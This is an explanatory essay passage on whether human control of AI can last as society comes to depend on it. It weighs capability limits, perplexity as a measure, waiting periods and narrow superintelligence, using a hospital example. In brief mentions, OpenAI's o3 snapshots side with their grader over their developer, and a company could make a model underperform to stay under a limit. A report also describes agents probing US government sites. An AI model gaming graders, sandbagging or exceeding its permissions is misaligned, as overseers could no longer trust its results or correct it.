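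This could happen to the hospital through a series of reasonable decisions. If it keeps enough staff to run its wards without the AI system, it has to pay for both the staff and the system. A rival hospital pays only for the system and charges less, so the first hospital lets its spare staff go to stay in business. Ten years later the off-switch is still there, but using it would mean closing the emergency department. In the earlier example, S has risen from 1 to 50, so staff who suspect that the system is making patients worse would need to be very sure before stopping it.

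People can depend on a system without permanently losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. The hospital could hire and train people again, but this might take years, and its current patients could not wait that long.

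### What would decide between them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give regulators time to respond, and they expect careless companies to suffer for their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward whoever drops expensive controls first, and they expect the governments that might forbid this to come under the same pressure. Who is right depends largely on whether control stays affordable as AI takes over more work, and whether anyone can make all the competitors pay for it.

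The United States has kept some backups for the technology it relies on and given up others. Airlines still have to put two pilots in the cockpit, although automation does most of the flying. But in 2010, the Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a radio navigation system that could have served as a backup for GPS, to save money. Congress called for a new land-based backup in 2018, but years later the country still did not have one.

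AI companies' recent behavior is also mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, even though Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. In September, OpenAI also delayed its latest model, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, a trait the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). These decisions count against the idea that competition always keeps companies from slowing down, though the delays were short.

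The companies doubt that they can go much further alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that they might struggle to agree. Altman's support for a slowdown has already helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants governments to change the incentives. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that in September President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. He had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers. Competition between countries is the sort of pressure on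 governments that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

Regular drills would provide better evidence. A hospital could switch off its AI system for one day each year and count the operations it had to postpone. If the number stayed about the same while the system took on more work, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about that hospital. It would support Kulveit and colleagues if the number rose every year, or if the hospital gave up the drills because it could no longer afford them. Researchers could also check whether hospitals that keep spare staff lose business to those that don't, or whether insurers charge hospitals without spare staff enough extra to cancel out their savings.

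### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

If control is falling behind, people can also slow AI down or limit what it can do. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

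Altman and Brockman accept that AI could become more capable without reducing human control, because a company with good enough safeguards could pass every limit. But they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so they evidently think the safeguards might never be good enough.

Their limits would apply to the gap between AI's abilities and people's. Sienicki and Sienicki instead consider the gap between what AI can do that has serious consequences and people's capacity to monitor and interrupt it. The two gaps can differ a great deal. Chess programs are far better than people but need hardly any control, while a mediocre hacking agent might need a lot. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and control, so their gap can't serve as a legal limit either.

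OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could keep training, whereas usually overseers need a reason to stop it. Someone would still have to judge the documents, and OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

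### Measuring the distance

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

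Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but made three objections to the measure.

Kaplan first objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues supports this, finding that people were worse than even small language models at guessing the next piece of a text. AI overtook people on this measure when it could do few jobs well, so perplexity does not measure how far ahead it is at running a hospital.

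He also thinks companies could easily game it. To stay under a limit, a company could make its model look worse, perhaps by training it to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other skills intact.

The last objection is the most serious for human control. Kaplan warns that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The same kind of training taught the snapshots of OpenAI's o3 to side with their grader over their developer. The limit might therefore lead to models that look weaker by this measure but are harder to trust. This is an objection to using perplexity as the measure, and Kaplan could still want a limit based on something else.

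### Waiting before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposes letting governments block risky training and having outside evaluators work inside the companies, but he opposes a general pause.

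A fixed wait slows fast development more than slow development. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days. If it could do nothing useful during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 270 days, and progress would slow by a third. If AI had already cut the time to 60 days, the same wait would raise it to 150 days, and progress would slow by 60%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

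The wait is long enough for some useful checks. OpenAI published its report on the July incident after about seven weeks, and the AI Security Institute took less than two months to strengthen its tests. But a harm that takes years to appear would not show up in that time.

Amodei's proposal assumes that control and speed conflict, and it leaves open how capable AI can eventually become. Its effect depends on what other AI work continues. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks but carried on with smaller research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

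### Superhuman at one thing

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would limit how many things a system can do. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he calls for "humanist superintelligence", which would always remain subordinate to people but exceed them in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He wants to avoid fully autonomous systems that can improve themselves endlessly. He thinks people can control a system that is superhuman at one job, but sees a conflict between control and unlimited scope or independence.

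Narrow systems should be easier to stop. A hospital with separate systems for diagnosis and drug orders could switch one off and keep the other, and a system that could only diagnose could do limited damage. But a narrow system's output is not necessarily easier to judge. A doctor may be unable to tell whether a superhuman diagnosis is right, even if the system that made it can do nothing else.

It is also unclear how narrow Suleyman's systems would be. One of his examples is an AI companion that eases the mental load of daily life, which might involve a person's work, health, money and friends. People could come to depend on it as much as a hospital depends on its scheduling system. Suleyman offers no way to ensure it would stay subordinate, and writes that no one yet has "reassuring answers" about how to contain or align these systems.
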